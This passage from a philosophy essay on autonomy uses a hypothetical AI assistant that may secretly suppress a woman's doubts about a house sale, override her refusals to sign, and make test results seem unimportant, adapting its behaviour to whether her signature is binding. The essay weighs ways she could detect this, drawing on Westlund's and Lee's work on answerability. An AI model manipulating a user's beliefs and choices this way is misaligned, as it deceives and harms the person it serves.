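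This is the most direct test of produced resistance, because Mara may keep finding that she meant to stop and signed anyway. Ordinary weakness of will can look the same, as when a smoker resolves to quit but keeps smoking. So she should compare the sale with something the assistant has no interest in. If she regularly acts on her objections to the plumber's bills but never on her objections to the buyer's terms, weakness of will doesn't explain the difference very well.

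Acting on an objection can also reveal a standby override, which the other tests might miss because the assistant does nothing as long as she is willing to sign the contract. But the test works only if she refuses something and the assistant would prevent that refusal. Refusing to buy a sofa shows only that she can refuse that purchase. Even refusing the contract on Tuesday might not reveal the override, because the assistant might allow it if it expected to get her signature on Friday.

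If the assistant suppresses her doubts, she may have no objection to act on, so she could toss a coin before each meeting and refuse to sign whenever it came up heads, however happy she felt about the terms. If it came up heads ten times and she signed nine of those times, something would be wrong, even if she had a plausible excuse each time.

The obvious risk is that the override works and she loses the house. Her lawyer could reduce this risk by arranging beforehand that nothing she signs is binding for a month. But a safer test also gives the assistant less reason to interfere. If it has information that her signature won't be binding, it can let her refuse.

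### Whether this is still self-monitoring

Most of these tests need a lawyer, a friend or a technician. Mara is still monitoring herself if she arranges the tests, takes the results seriously and changes her mind because of them. In the same way, a woman who asks her husband to tell her when she interrupts people, and stops when he tells her, is monitoring herself with his help. If Mara's brother instead watched her for signs of interference and cancelled the sale on her behalf, he would be doing the monitoring for her.

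Andrea Westlund gives a reason to think that openness to others is part of governing oneself. She says an autonomous person must hold herself "answerable to external, critical perspectives" on the commitments that guide her reasoning (quoted in Lee 2022, *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*). This disposition is part of her own psychology, so she can have it when she is alone. But it involves other people, because she accepts that they can ask her for reasons and that she may owe them a reply.

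Westlund contrasts two wives who defer to their husbands. One is about to move for her husband's job, though it means giving up a great deal in her own life. When a friend asks why, she struggles to answer and can only say that she wants him to have what he wants. The other believes that wives should defer, says why and is willing to argue about it. Westlund thinks only the second governs herself, however bad her arguments are. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund (2011) adds that holding oneself answerable requires some humility, since a person must be open to finding that she can't defend her commitments. Christman had suggested that answerability is just the ability to sort through one's reasons properly. Westlund replies that a deeply deferential person may have that ability but doesn't expect herself to use it.

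On this view, Mara's tests are a way to be accountable for what she says about her own mind. When her friend opens the envelope and tells her that she missed seven of nine bad clauses, Mara should give her friend a better answer than "I felt sure".

The view also gives a plausible result about doubt suppression. Suppose Mara's lawyer asks why she is willing to wait a year for her money. She thinks the question is fair and tries to answer it, but the assistant weakens every doubt it raises. She seems answerable and may sincerely believe that she is. However, Westlund says that a person's autonomy depends partly on how she would respond in other circumstances, and no question about the clause could change Mara's mind. Similarly, Westlund describes a depressed person's reasoning as "psychologically insulated" from contrary considerations. So Mara isn't really answerable for this decision, even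 if she answers every question about it.

Giving good answers doesn't prove that a person is answerable either. Lee worries that being articulate can hide the effects of an oppressive upbringing, and it can hide an assistant's influence too. In the choice blindness experiments, people argued fluently for opinions they had rejected a few minutes earlier. Even if Mara defends the late-payment clause impressively, her lawyer should still look at the results of the on and off days.

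Some people dislike justifying themselves. Lee discusses a patient who refused skin-graft surgery that might have saved her life and wouldn't tell her doctors why. Westlund thought the patient's independence controlled her, so she wasn't governing her decision. Lee is more cautious, because a demand for reasons can burden or threaten vulnerable people. Westlund also allows people to reflect in private, and says they owe answers only to someone whose relationship with them makes the question reasonable. If Mara refused to take part in any tests, her brother couldn't treat her refusal as proof that the assistant was controlling her, because she might just be tired of people examining her.

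Being answerable also doesn't rule out a standby override. Mara could consider every objection her friends raised, be ready to change her mind, and sign because no objection convinced her. She would be fully answerable for her decision, yet the assistant would have stopped her from making any other. According to its abstract, *Answerability*, a chapter written in reply to Westlund, argues that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. That seems right about Mara's life as a whole, for the reasons republicans give.

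Finally, Mara has to understand the results and be able to act on them. Even if the lawyer keeps the record in a safe, the assistant may be influencing Mara's mind when she reads it. It could make a score of two out of nine seem unimportant, or make her forget to ask for the result. She can partly guard against this by telling her lawyer in advance what to do if the score is low, such as refusing to complete the sale until the assistant has been off for a month. The lawyer would then be carrying out her own decision. But if she never gave such an instruction, and the assistant now keeps her from caring about any result, only other people can learn from the tests that something is wrong. They may be able to protect her, but she is no longer monitoring herself.
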